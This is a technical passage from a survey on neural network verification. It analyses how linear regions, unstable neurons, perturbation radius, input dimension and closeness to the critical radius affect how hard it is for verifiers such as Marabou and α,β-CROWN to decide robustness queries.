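The assumptions suit a network at initialisation. In principle they can also hold during training, but nothing guarantees that the constants stay small. To check this, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected digit classifiers and counted every region on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near N²/2, as their theory predicts for two dimensions, then fell slightly and recovered. Training on randomly relabelled images, which a network can only memorise, produced slightly more regions along lines through the input space. The count never changed by more than a small constant factor in any of the experiments. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of these experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more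 regions than deep ones.

For networks with few inputs, this is strong evidence that 2^N is far too high an estimate. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic suggests T = 1 for a count over the whole input space, which gives N^d/d! ≈ 2 × 10^10, compared with 2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90.

The theorem is almost uninformative for image classifiers. With 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, N^d/d! is about 10^421, which is larger than 2^1000 ≈ 10^301, the number of on/off patterns that 1,000 neurons could possibly have. The counts on lines and planes do not help either, because an ε-box around an image varies in hundreds of dimensions at once. The box may also be smaller than the smallest cube the theorem covers.

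### Small regions around data points

Robustness queries concern the neighbourhoods of particular inputs, where activation patterns may be denser than elsewhere. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) examines networks whose neurons output the largest of several affine functions, a generalisation of ReLU. In deep networks of this kind, training on digits moderately increased the number of regions, especially around the training data.

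A region contains only one activation pattern if every point in it is closer to the centre than the nearest point where a neuron changes phase. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to that nearest point from 10,000 random points in several digit classifiers. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of neurons, and the results were similar for training and test images. For 192 neurons, this is between 0.002 and 0.008. On the same pixel scale, a box with ε = 0.1 contains every input within a distance of 0.1, so a typical box of that size should contain more than one pattern, although the distances varied over many orders of magnitude between inputs.

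*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) tracks the number of regions in small balls around training, test and random points as the network trains. Its algorithm computes an upper bound of the form 2^C. If C = 0, the ball contains a single region, so one linear program is enough to answer a query over the ball or any polyhedral region inside it. If C > 0, the true number of regions could be well below 2^C, for the same reasons that it can be well below 2^U. The bounds were relatively small for small radii, and the study also counted the points with C = 0.

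### Patterns and subproblems

A verifier may visit far fewer subproblems than there are patterns in the region. Take 20 inputs, each in [−1, 1], and let the output be

y = 0.1 + Σ ReLU(xᵢ)

All 1,048,576 patterns occur, but interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.1, so the property y > 0 holds and the verifier needs only one subproblem. Likewise, when the verifier closes a branch early, it doesn't have to compute which patterns that branch contains.

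Measured searches are correspondingly short. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) ran the verifier Marabou on ACAS Xu queries. The existing version of Marabou proved 99 properties after visiting an average of 1,724 search states. This average excludes 40 queries that reached the 20-minute limit, some of which may need far longer searches.

A verifier can also visit many more subproblems than there are patterns. Suppose a network has one input x in [0, 1] and 20 neurons with pre-activations

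zᵢ = x − i/21,  i = 1, …, 20

As x increases, the neurons become active in order, so only 21 patterns occur. If the verifier fixes neuron 10 as active, then x ≥ 10/21 and neuron 5 must be active too. With basic bound propagation, however, the verifier still treats neuron 5 as unstable and may split it, which creates a subproblem that contains no input. If the bounds remain inconclusive, the splitting can continue until the search tree has 2^20 branches for the 21 patterns that occur.

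Detecting empty subproblems immediately would prevent this. Suppose P patterns occur in the region and U neurons are unstable. At each depth of the tree, at most P subproblems contain any input, and only those are split, each into two. The tree therefore has at most 2PU + 1 subproblems. For 20 neurons and 211 patterns, this is 8,441, compared with 2,097,151 in the full tree.

With one hidden layer, a linear program can check exactly whether a subproblem is empty, because each fixed phase is a linear inequality on the input. In deeper networks, the phase of a later neuron gives a linear inequality on the input only after the verifier has fixed the unstable neurons in earlier layers. Until then, the verifier has to use relaxed constraints and may fail to detect that the subproblem is empty.

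### The cost of enumerating regions

Some methods do examine the patterns one by one. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses such a method to check the safety of systems that change continuously over time, such as robots. A barrier certificate is a function h of the system's state. The set where h ≥ 0 must contain all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the system must never be able to leave that set.

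If h is a ReLU network, it is affine on each region, so it is enough to check the regions that meet the boundary h = 0. In each of these, the system's direction of motion must not point out of the set. The algorithm finds one boundary region by repeatedly halving a line segment between a point where h is positive and one where it is negative. It then uses linear programs to find which faces of that region the boundary crosses, moves to the neighbouring regions across those faces, and repeats until it finds no new ones.

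The table gives some of Ren and colleagues' results. The "maximum regions" column lists the values from the formulas above for the whole input space, and the boundary regions are only part of that space.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Boundary regions found | Maximum regions | Enumeration time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 48 | 529 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 128 | 188 | 8,257 | 204.62 |
| 3 | 96 | 2,584 | 147,537 | 415.72 |
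| 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | 2.2 × 10^10 | 18,506.32 |
| 4 | 48 | 8,762 | 213,053 | 9,912.56 |
| 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 60,460 | 18,601.99 |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | 6,300,100 | 31,099.56 |

With two inputs, the boundary is a curve. Trained networks with one hidden layer of 32, 64, 96 and 128 neurons had 48, 98, 146 and 188 boundary regions, or about 1.5 per neuron. This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's result that the number of regions along a curve grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

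Enumeration time rises steeply with the number of inputs. The last network in the table has only 24 neurons, but enumerating its regions took more than eight and a half hours. This is partly because it has more regions, and partly because the time per region rose from less than 0.1 seconds for the smallest network to about four seconds for this one. Checking the system's direction of movement then took another 13 seconds. Enumeration took most of the time in nearly all the tests, although the checks took longer for one network with six inputs and 16 neurons.

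The method is still faster than its predecessor in most cases. The earlier method also examined combinations of neighbouring regions, and it ran out of memory on six of the 24 networks. Neither method can do the equivalent of closing a branch early, so each must process every region on the boundary. The number of regions in a network with L hidden layers of at most n neurons can grow as n^(Ld). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that enumeration is nonetheless essentially optimal in the worst case, under a standard complexity assumption.

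### Ruling out phase combinations

A verifier can avoid many impossible combinations if it records how the neurons' phases depend on each other. In the network with 20 ordered neurons, each neuron after the first can be active only if the one before it is. These 19 implications reduce the 1,048,576 combinations to the 21 that occur. The two neurons in the *Clip-and-Verify* example had a similar dependency.

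Davis and Wu search for such links systematically. Before the main search, their method fixes each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and quickly recomputes the bounds each time. If one phase is impossible, the neuron must be in the other. If fixing one neuron forces the phase of another, the method stores that implication. At each later subproblem, a solver for logical formulas checks the phases fixed so far against the stored facts. If it finds a contradiction, the verifier can discard the subproblem without computing any bounds for it.

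The trial splits can also tighten bounds. Every input puts the tested neuron in one phase or the other, so a bound that holds in both phases holds over the whole region. In the three-neuron example, interval arithmetic gives z₃ ≥ 0.5 whether the first neuron is active or inactive. This proves that the third neuron is stable, with no need for a permanent split.

Another source of facts is the search itself. When a verifier closes a branch, it can store the phases that made this possible as a cut, a constraint that excludes the same combination everywhere else in the tree. Suppose the branch had neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive. With the variables aᵢ from the mixed-integer model (1 for active, 0 for inactive), the cut is

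a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1

Only the excluded combination violates this inequality. A cut may also exclude patterns that do occur in the region, provided the verifier has shown that they contain no counterexample.

A cut that names fewer phases excludes more combinations. With 20 unstable neurons, a cut that names ten phases removes 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and one that names two removes 2^18 = 262,144. Davis and Wu therefore use the stored implications to delete unnecessary phases from each cut. For example, they can delete "neuron 9 active" from a cut that also contains "neuron 10 active", because the second implies the first.

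They added all these techniques to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, both of which already learned cuts. With a 20-minute limit, Marabou's proofs on ACAS Xu rose from 99 to 124, and its timeouts fell from 40 to 15. On digit classifiers, proofs rose from 102 to 137. On SafeNLP, a benchmark of language-processing networks, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute the drop in counterexamples to changes in search order, which can delay reaching a branch with a counterexample.

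The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller, with one to four more proofs on each of four image benchmarks. On one of them, the average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time per proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. On another, the number of subproblems rose slightly.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from excluding phase combinations. On the ACAS Xu queries where the logical check ran, it closed an average of eight subproblems out of 729 tested, while the trial splits tightened an average of 733 bounds. These counts do not measure the two effects directly, because one early closure can remove a large part of the tree, but the tighter bounds may well have contributed more than the logical check.

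## Input dimension and the size of the perturbation

The input region determines which neurons can change phase, before a verifier starts to rule out combinations of phases. For the first hidden layer, an exact formula gives the effect of the region's size and dimension.

### The first-layer rule

A first-layer neuron computes z = w·x + b. Suppose the region is a box of radius ε around x₀. Moving coordinate xᵢ by ε changes z by ε|wᵢ|, and because the coordinates move independently, all these changes can push z in the same direction. The pre-activation therefore takes every value from w·x₀ + b − ε Σ|wᵢ| to w·x₀ + b + ε Σ|wᵢ|, and the neuron is unstable exactly when

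|w·x₀ + b| < ε Σ|wᵢ|

The calculation uses no relaxation, so every first-layer neuron that appears unstable truly is. Tjeng and colleagues therefore never use linear programming to bound that layer.

Each neuron thus has its own threshold radius, |w·x₀ + b| / Σ|wᵢ|, and the number of unstable neurons rises in steps as ε passes these thresholds. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) has a small example in which one neuron's pre-activation ranges from −δ − 2 to δ − 2, where δ is the size of the region, so the neuron becomes unstable once δ exceeds 2. In large networks the thresholds are close together, and the number of unstable neurons climbs quickly.

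How quickly depends on the number of inputs, d. Suppose that a neuron's weights all have the same magnitude and that its weight vector has length 1. Then |wᵢ| = 1/√d, and Σ|wᵢ| = √d. Suppose also that the pre-activations at x₀ follow a standard normal distribution. The expected share of unstable neurons is then the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ε√d of zero, which gives these values:

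| Inputs | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 52% |
| 784 | 22% | 99.5% |
| 3,072 | 42% | over 99.9% |

The last two rows match the sizes of standard digit images and small colour photographs. The factor √d appears because the terms of w·x₀ usually have mixed signs and largely cancel, whereas the worst perturbation changes each coordinate so that all the effects add up in the same harmful direction. Quadrupling the number of inputs therefore has the same effect as doubling the radius.

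Trained networks break these assumptions. For a weight vector of length 1, Σ|wᵢ| can be anywhere between 1 and √d, and it reaches √d only in the worst case, when all the weights have equal magnitude. A convolutional neuron that reads a patch of 4 × 4 grey pixels has only 16 inputs, which would reduce the share of unstable neurons at ε = 0.1 from 99.5 to 31 per cent. If the region contains only valid images, a black pixel can get brighter but not darker, so its range is half as wide. Pre-activations in a trained network also may not be centred on zero or have a spread of 1.

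In Tjeng and colleagues' classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, an average of 298 neurons, or 60 per cent, were unstable at ε = 0.1. This count is exact because the network has no deeper layers. In their network with two hidden layers of 200, only 14 per cent looked unstable. Its training included a penalty on the absolute values of the first-layer weights, which are summed on the right-hand side of the rule.

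### Deeper layers

For each neuron in the second layer, interval arithmetic adds the ranges of the first layer's outputs, scaled by the absolute weights, just as it adds the terms ε|wᵢ| in the first layer. A wide first layer can therefore make the second layer's ranges much larger.

In the example with 784 inputs and ε = 0.01, each first-layer pre-activation can move by 0.28 either way. Suppose the first layer has 200 neurons, and each second-layer neuron has no bias and a weight vector of length 1, with equal magnitudes and random signs. ReLU halves the width of a range on average, so interval arithmetic gives each second-layer pre-activation a range of √200 × 0.14, or about 2, either way. Since these pre-activations are typically about 0.7 from zero, the share of apparently unstable neurons rises from 22 per cent in the first layer to over 99 per cent in the second.

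Under the same assumptions, each layer of n neurons multiplies the ratio of movement to typical size by √(n/2), so even a network with few inputs can have many unstable neurons in its later layers. With five inputs and layers of 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, the share of unstable neurons at ε = 0.01 would be 2 per cent in the first layer, 9 in the second, 42 in the third and over 99 in the fourth.

Much of this growth comes from loose intervals. If the first-layer phases stayed fixed over the region, each second-layer pre-activation would be an affine function of the input, and the first-layer rule would apply to its combined weights. In the example with 784 inputs, random signs make many contributions to these weights cancel, so a second-layer pre-activation could move by only about 0.16, and roughly 18 per cent of the neurons would be unstable. This estimate is rough because 22 per cent of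 the first-layer neurons do change phase. Linear bound propagation can capture much, but not all, of this cancellation.

### Measurements on a fixed network

To measure the effect of the radius, a test should fix the network and the central input and change only ε. *Reluplex* (2017) includes such a test of the verifier it introduces, also called Reluplex, which combines the simplex method for linear programming with splits on neurons. The test used one ACAS Xu network, five input points and five radii. The table gives the times in seconds for three of the points.

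| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 609 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 24 (counterexample) | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 239 (counterexample) | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 135 (counterexample) | 863 | 14,560 |

At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold made the query take about 2,400 times as long. Between radii of 0.025 and 0.1, the solving time grew 16-fold at point 3, 66-fold at point 5 and 103-fold at point 2, where it rose from 57 to 5,880 seconds. The region's volume grew faster than the solving time, increasing 4⁵ = 1,024-fold in five dimensions. These results cover only a few points on one network, so they cannot establish a general growth rate.

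Point 1 does not follow the pattern. Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove the property at 0.025 but only 24 seconds to find a counterexample at 0.05. A larger region can therefore be easier to check once it contains a counterexample, and queries near the radius where the answer changes present additional difficulties.

Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable neurons over a range of radii on three digit classifiers, all trained to be robust at ε = 0.1. The number rose with ε on all three, but only the small convolutional network with certified training showed a sharp jump, just past 0.102. The jump likely occurred because certified training favours tight bounds at the chosen radius and does little to keep neurons stable beyond it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, see a similar weakness in an earlier method that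 penalises unstable neurons during training, because the penalty depends on neuron bounds that often shift when the radius changes.

König gives figures for a larger set of networks. Of 2,500 queries about digit classifiers, the verifier VeriNet failed to answer 701 at ε = 0.012 and 1,066 at ε = 0.2. For another verifier, nnenum, failures rose from 746 to 1,905. These failures include timeouts and runs that exhausted memory. The rise might have been larger if none of the queries at ε = 0.2 had counterexamples that are easy to find.

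Many published comparisons across radii use a separately trained network for each one, and these can hide the effect of ε. Tjeng and colleagues' results for the small convolutional architecture with certified training are an example:

| ε in training and verification | Apparently unstable | Provably active | Mean time (s) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1,553 | 3.52 | 1.89% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 3,203 | 7.32 | 4.23% |
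| 0.3 | 151 | 3,991 | 5.13 | 11.40% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 4,353 | 5.07 | 26.13% |

Each row of this table is a different network that had learned to stay stable at its own radius. Across the rows, a fourfold increase in radius comes with only 43 per cent more unstable neurons and 44 per cent more solving time. At ε = 0.4, 91 per cent of the neurons were always active within the region, and the network misclassified a quarter of the unperturbed test images. The table shows that training can offset a larger radius, with some loss of accuracy, but it gives little evidence of what happens when ε grows on a given network.

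### Splitting the input region or the neurons

A verifier that splits the input region reduces ε one coordinate at a time. Halving the range of xⱼ subtracts ε|wⱼ|/2 from the right-hand side of the first-layer rule. If the weights have equal magnitudes, this narrows the range of each first-layer neuron by 10 per cent with five inputs, but by only 0.06 per cent with 784. To halve ε in every coordinate, the verifier has to split the region into 2^d boxes, which means 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for an image of a digit.

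If the bounds are tight enough only on boxes of radius r, covering a region of radius ε in d dimensions takes about (ε/r)^d boxes. Real searches need fewer because they split boxes only where the bounds are too loose. Even so, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) warns that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

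Input splitting has advantages when the network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues point out that both halves of a split box always contain input points, so the verifier never wastes time on the empty subproblems that neuron splits can create. Splitting the box also tightens the bounds in earlier layers, which a neuron split may leave unchanged.

The choice of which input coordinate to split also matters. The simplest rule halves the longest range, but *Closing the Loop* notes that this ignores how the network depends on each input. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB instead estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, this reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of about ten.

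BaBSB, which splits the input domain, settled 98.4 per cent of 188 ACAS Xu properties within an hour, while Reluplex, which splits neurons, settled 79.3 per cent in two hours. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presents ReluVal, another input-splitting verifier, which was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen ACAS Xu properties tested. BaBSB and ReluVal also compute bounds differently from Reluplex, so neither result isolates the effect of input splitting.

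Bunel and colleagues compared two versions of their verifier that used the same kind of bounds. One halves the longest input range, and the other splits neurons in a fixed order. On ACAS Xu the difference was small. Most of the advantage over older verifiers came from choosing splits well and recomputing the bounds after each split.

Even when the input has few dimensions, a large region can require an enormous search. Zhou and colleagues tested input splitting on a neural controller for a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. The property had to hold over a wide range of physical states, not just a small box around one state. α,β-CROWN reached the three-day limit without an answer. With the full form of Clip-and-Verify, the proof took 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems.

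On images, splitting on a neuron can constrain many pixels at once, because the neuron's phase can depend on every pixel it reads. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that can split on either inputs or neurons, gives this as the reason neuron splitting can handle more inputs.

However, splitting neurons is not enough. Bunel and colleagues compared verifiers on queries about digit classifiers that a mixed-integer solver could answer within 100 seconds. BaBSB answered some of them but did much worse than the solver, partly because it has to estimate the value of a cut for each of the 784 pixels. Four verifiers that split neurons, including Reluplex, answered none. BaBSR also splits neurons, but it outperformed the solver. It combined a good rule for choosing neurons with bounds that were loose but quick to compute.

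There is no fixed number of inputs at which neuron splitting becomes the better choice. In Bunel and colleagues' controlled tests, almost every method took longer as the number of inputs grew. But on a set of small artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs, the input-splitting methods performed worst. The neurons within each layer of these networks were strongly correlated, so fixing one neuron could nearly fix several others. Splitting a single input does not have this advantage. A verifier does not have to commit to one method in advance. The one described in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) scores every input coordinate and every unstable neuron by its contribution to the size of the computed output set, then splits whichever has the highest score.

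### Nominal and effective dimension

A query's nominal dimension is its number of input coordinates, but its difficulty probably depends more on the number of independent directions in which the region extends and to which the margin is sensitive. If the margin depends on only three of an image's 784 pixels, a verifier can ignore the rest and split those three, as if the network had three inputs. In hardness theorems stated in terms of input dimension, the dimension of this query is still 784.

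The directions that most affect the margin may not align with individual input coordinates. Suppose the margin depends only on the sum of all 784 pixels. Halving one pixel's range narrows the range of the sum by only 0.06 per cent, so input splitting works badly even though only one direction matters. Splitting on a neuron that changes phase at the middle of the sum's range halves that range. Low effective dimension therefore helps input splitting only if the sensitive directions are close to individual coordinates. It can help neuron splitting in more cases, provided the network has neurons that respond to those directions. The margin's gradients provide one way to estimate the effective dimension and may also help predict timeouts.

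Rotating an image changes hundreds of pixels, but the angle alone determines their values, so the set of rotated images has only one dimension. A verifier could enclose this set in one large convex region of pixel values, but the region would also contain images that are not rotations of the original. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) shows that some of these can belong to a different class, in which case no proof over the whole region is possible. Input splitting, here over the range of angles, is therefore essential even for images.

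*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) takes this approach by dividing the transformation's parameters into small ranges, computing an interval for each pixel over each range, and passing the intervals through the network. The intervals are narrow because each covers only a small change in the parameters.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) tested such splits on 100 digit images and a network with seven layers of 200 neurons. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, combined with small changes in contrast and brightness, dividing the angle into more parts raised the share of images the verifier could prove robust. For rotations of up to 40 degrees, divided into 200 parts, the verifier proved 82.1 per cent of the parts but the full range for only 15 per cent of the images, because one unproved part leaves the whole query open.

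## How closeness to the critical radius affects difficulty

A larger perturbation radius ε makes more neurons unstable, but it does not always make a query harder. The *Reluplex* test showed that a query can take less time to solve once the region contains a counterexample. The smallest ε at which a counterexample exists is the input's critical radius. Because a larger box contains every smaller one, the property holds at every radius below the critical radius and fails at every radius above it.

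The survey *SoK* (2020) explains that branch-and-bound ends without splitting if the first lower bound on the smallest margin in the region is positive, or if the first upper bound is zero or negative. The lower bound comes from a relaxation. The upper bound comes from an attack, since the margin at any input in the region is an upper bound on the smallest margin. The verifier has to search only if neither bound settles the query.

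### A worked example

Suppose the smallest margin in the box of radius ε around some input is 1 − 5ε, so the critical radius is 0.2. Suppose also that a relaxation gives a lower bound of 1 − 10ε on this margin, and that the best input an attack can find has margin 1 − 4ε.

| ε | Smallest margin | Relaxation | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Proved at once |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.40 | Search needed, property holds |
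| 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.24 | Search needed, property holds |
| 0.22 | −0.10 | −1.20 | 0.12 | Search needed, counterexample exists |
| 0.30 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −0.20 | Refuted at once |

The query is easy below 0.1 and above 0.25, and the hard band lies between them.

Within the band, proofs should get harder as ε approaches 0.2. The verifier can close the branch that contains the worst input only when the relaxation error there is smaller than the true margin. Splitting has to reduce that error from 0.75 to below 0.25 at ε = 0.15, from 0.95 to below 0.05 at 0.19, and from 0.995 to below 0.005 at 0.199. Above 0.2 no proof exists, and the search ends when the verifier finds a counterexample. The solving time then depends on how soon the verifier reaches a branch where it can find one, so the time probably varies more.

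Better methods narrow the band from both sides. A relaxation that gives 1 − 6ε proves the property for radii up to 0.167, and an attack that reaches 1 − 4.8ε refutes it from 0.208 upward. The band shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.04. The critical radius stays at 0.2 because it depends only on the network and the input.

A query close to the critical radius can still be easy, because closeness matters only when the bounds are loose. If no neuron changes phase in the box, one linear program is enough to decide the query, even at ε = 0.1999.

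A relaxation can realistically fall short of the critical radius by a factor of two, although real margins do not change linearly with the radius. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact critical radii for two small digit classifiers with standard training, taking the critical radius to be the size of the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. On average, the best relaxation they compared could prove robustness to less than half that radius, and the shortfall was larger for the deeper network. Those relaxations date from 2018 or earlier, and newer ones are often tighter.

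### Critical radii vary between inputs

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated critical radii for twelve fully connected digit classifiers, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. For each image, they ran a binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with an hour of processor time per query. They call the spread of the critical radii over a set of images a robustness distribution.

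Their search runs two queries at once and stops any that becomes redundant. A proof at one radius settles all smaller radii, and a counterexample settles all larger ones. Even so, the search averaged about 12 queries and nearly two hours per training image.

The average critical radius ranged from 0.027 to 0.073 between networks, and the radii of individual images varied far more. For eleven of the twelve networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. The radius depends on both the image and the network. When Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by critical radius on two different networks, the rankings correlated on average at 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images.

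Most benchmarks use one radius for all images, so some queries are far below their critical radius and others far above it. On a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, 93 per cent of the correctly classified training images were robust at ε = 0.012 and 66 per cent at ε = 0.04. The average solving time at either radius combines easy proofs, easy refutations and hard queries near the critical radius.

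This makes trends at shared radii hard to interpret. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for regions in which a limited number of pixels can change freely. The verifier settled 99.8 per cent of its queries as verified when the limit was three pixels, 98.8 per cent at four and 86.6 per cent at five. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) also reports longer times at larger radii on the same network. Neither result shows where the queries lay relative to their own critical radii. The trend reverses once counterexamples become common. Liu and colleagues found that, at a radius of 0.3, a verifier quickly refuted many properties of one adversarially trained network, which shortened its average time.

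### Timeouts around the critical radius

If every query in a binary search finishes, the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample are one grid step apart. Timeouts and crashes leave a wider gap. Bosman and colleagues found such gaps for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs on the twelve networks that classify digits. They were much more common on other networks, most of which the group verified with α,β-CROWN. The table gives results for test images, with a one-hour limit per query.

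| Network | Training | Images with failures in the gap | Average gap | Average proven radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 | Standard | 19% | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| Digits, convolutional | Standard | 78% | 0.016 | 0.127 |
| Digits, convolutional | Adversarial (ε = 0.1) | 99% | 0.053 | 0.133 |
| Traffic signs, six hidden layers of 1,024 | Standard | 63% | 0.010 | 0.007 |
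| Traffic signs, six hidden layers of 1,024 | Adversarial | 85% | 0.029 | 0.015 |

The gap roughly measures the hard band that remains after an hour of search per query. It cannot be smaller than the grid step, which was 0.002 for digits and 0.004 for traffic signs. On the adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the gap ran on average from 0.015 to 0.044, a factor of about three, compared with 2.5 for the band in the worked example.

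The running times on that network suggest that difficulty rises and falls abruptly near the critical radius. The searches took 1,180 hours in total, nearly all of it spent on the 1,169 queries that reached the one-hour limit. The average time per query implies that about 870 other queries finished, in less than a minute each on average. Few queries can have taken an intermediate time such as half an hour.

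Bosman and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of queries near the transition from robust to non-robust. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. A binary search increasingly tests radii close to the critical one, so many of its timeouts would occur there even if all radii were equally hard. The gap is also defined by the queries the verifier failed to answer. A fairer test would sample radii evenly on both sides of each critical radius and record every solving time.

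### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Just above the critical radius, difficulty depends on how often attacks fail. Tjeng and colleagues could measure this for the four certifiably trained digit classifiers in the previous section because their complete verifier determined whether each test image had a counterexample. Among correctly classified images with a counterexample, projected gradient descent failed to find one for 11 per cent at ε = 0.1, 18 per cent at 0.2, 21 per cent at 0.3 and 43 per cent at 0.4.

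They then grouped the vulnerable images by critical radius. The attack, run once from a random starting point in the box, nearly always succeeded when the critical radius was small. Its success rate fell sharply on all four networks as the critical radius approached ε.

The attack moves downhill from its starting point, so it succeeds only if that point leads to a counterexample. When ε barely exceeds the critical radius, counterexamples are likely to occupy only a small part of the box, so fewer starting points lead to them. Repeating the attack from different points should miss fewer counterexamples. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that relying on attacks alone is risky, since training could produce a network that looks robust because most of its counterexamples lie just inside the tested radius.

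### Solving time against relative radius

The most direct evidence would be a plot of solving time against the ratio of ε to each input's critical radius. Such plots are rare, partly because finding the critical radius requires solving the hardest queries.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest substitute for a direct test, using queries with known answers. One construction picks a point where the margin is exactly zero, places the input at distance 0.02 from it, and sets the query radius slightly below 0.02. The networks have 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which raise their weighted sums to the tenth power instead of applying ReLU. α,β-CROWN had 300 seconds for each query.

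| ε | Share of distance to known boundary point | Proved | Timeouts | Average time of proofs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 75% | 5 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 0.019 | 95% | 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.0199 | 99.5% | 1 | 4 | 7.9 |

Successful proofs took about the same time at every radius, but timeouts became much more common. The change is again abrupt, though the table has only five queries per row and covers only the robust side. The known boundary point gives only an upper limit on the critical radius, because another part of the boundary could be closer. Troxell and colleagues searched each box numerically from 50 random starting points and discarded the query if they found a closer part, which makes one unlikely in the remaining queries but does not rule it out.

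A separate comparison on single queries shows that difficulty also depends on the verifier. At ε = 0.018, α,β-CROWN finished in 35 seconds, while NeuralSAT timed out after 360 seconds. α,β-CROWN still succeeded at ε = 0.0198 but timed out at 0.0199.

Troxell and colleagues also generated 31 ReLU queries at set fractions of the exact critical radius, from 0.5 to above 0.999. These could provide the missing plot, but the published totals pool all the fractions and network sizes. With ten minutes per query, α,β-CROWN proved 19 of the 31 and NeuralSAT proved 27.

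A search for the critical radius runs many similar queries on one input, so a verifier can save time by reusing earlier work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) narrows an interval around the critical radius and reuses conflicts, which are phase combinations that earlier queries ruled out. A combination ruled out in one box is also ruled out in every smaller box around the same input, but not necessarily in a larger one.

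Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, instead reuse a mixed-integer solver's search tree and cuts, partly because running times tend to become prohibitive near the boundary. Reuse let the solver answer some queries that it could not finish from scratch, although it is not among the fastest solvers.

### A comparison with random satisfiability

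Random satisfiability problems have a peak in difficulty. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables, and each clause requires at least one of three variables or their negations to be true. A random clause rules out one eighth of assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average.

As the number of clauses grows, large random formulas change abruptly from almost always solvable to almost never solvable. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests for language models, puts this threshold at about 4.267 clauses per variable and notes that formulas near it are typically the hardest. Formulas far from the threshold are usually easier because they either have many solutions or lead to contradictions early in the search.

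Shrinking ε resembles adding clauses to a 3-SAT formula, since both leave less room for a solution (in verification, a counterexample). Difficulty also peaks in the middle for a similar reason, because the quick ways to reach either answer fail there. But a critical radius belongs to one input and one network, and the answer always changes exactly there, whereas the 3-SAT threshold describes a family of random formulas. Near that threshold, some formulas have solutions and others do not, and an individual formula can be easy.

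Unlike random formulas, a set of images has no threshold at a shared radius. In the digit example, the share of robust images fell from 93 to 66 per cent as ε more than tripled. Results about random formulas therefore cannot predict how hard a particular network will be to verify near its critical radii.

### Numerical errors at the boundary

Very close to the critical radius, a verifier may answer wrongly, because computers round numbers and solvers accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. In the worked example, the smallest margin at 99.9 per cent of the critical radius is 1 − 5 × 0.1998 = 0.001. An output error slightly larger than 0.001 would make this robust query appear to have a counterexample.

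Such an error can arise in the mixed-integer model. If a solver accepts a = 10⁻⁶ as zero and a neuron has the upper bound u = 1,000, the constraint h ≤ ua lets the neuron output 0.001 even though it is inactive. Looser bounds increase both u and the possible error, and errors from several neurons can add up.

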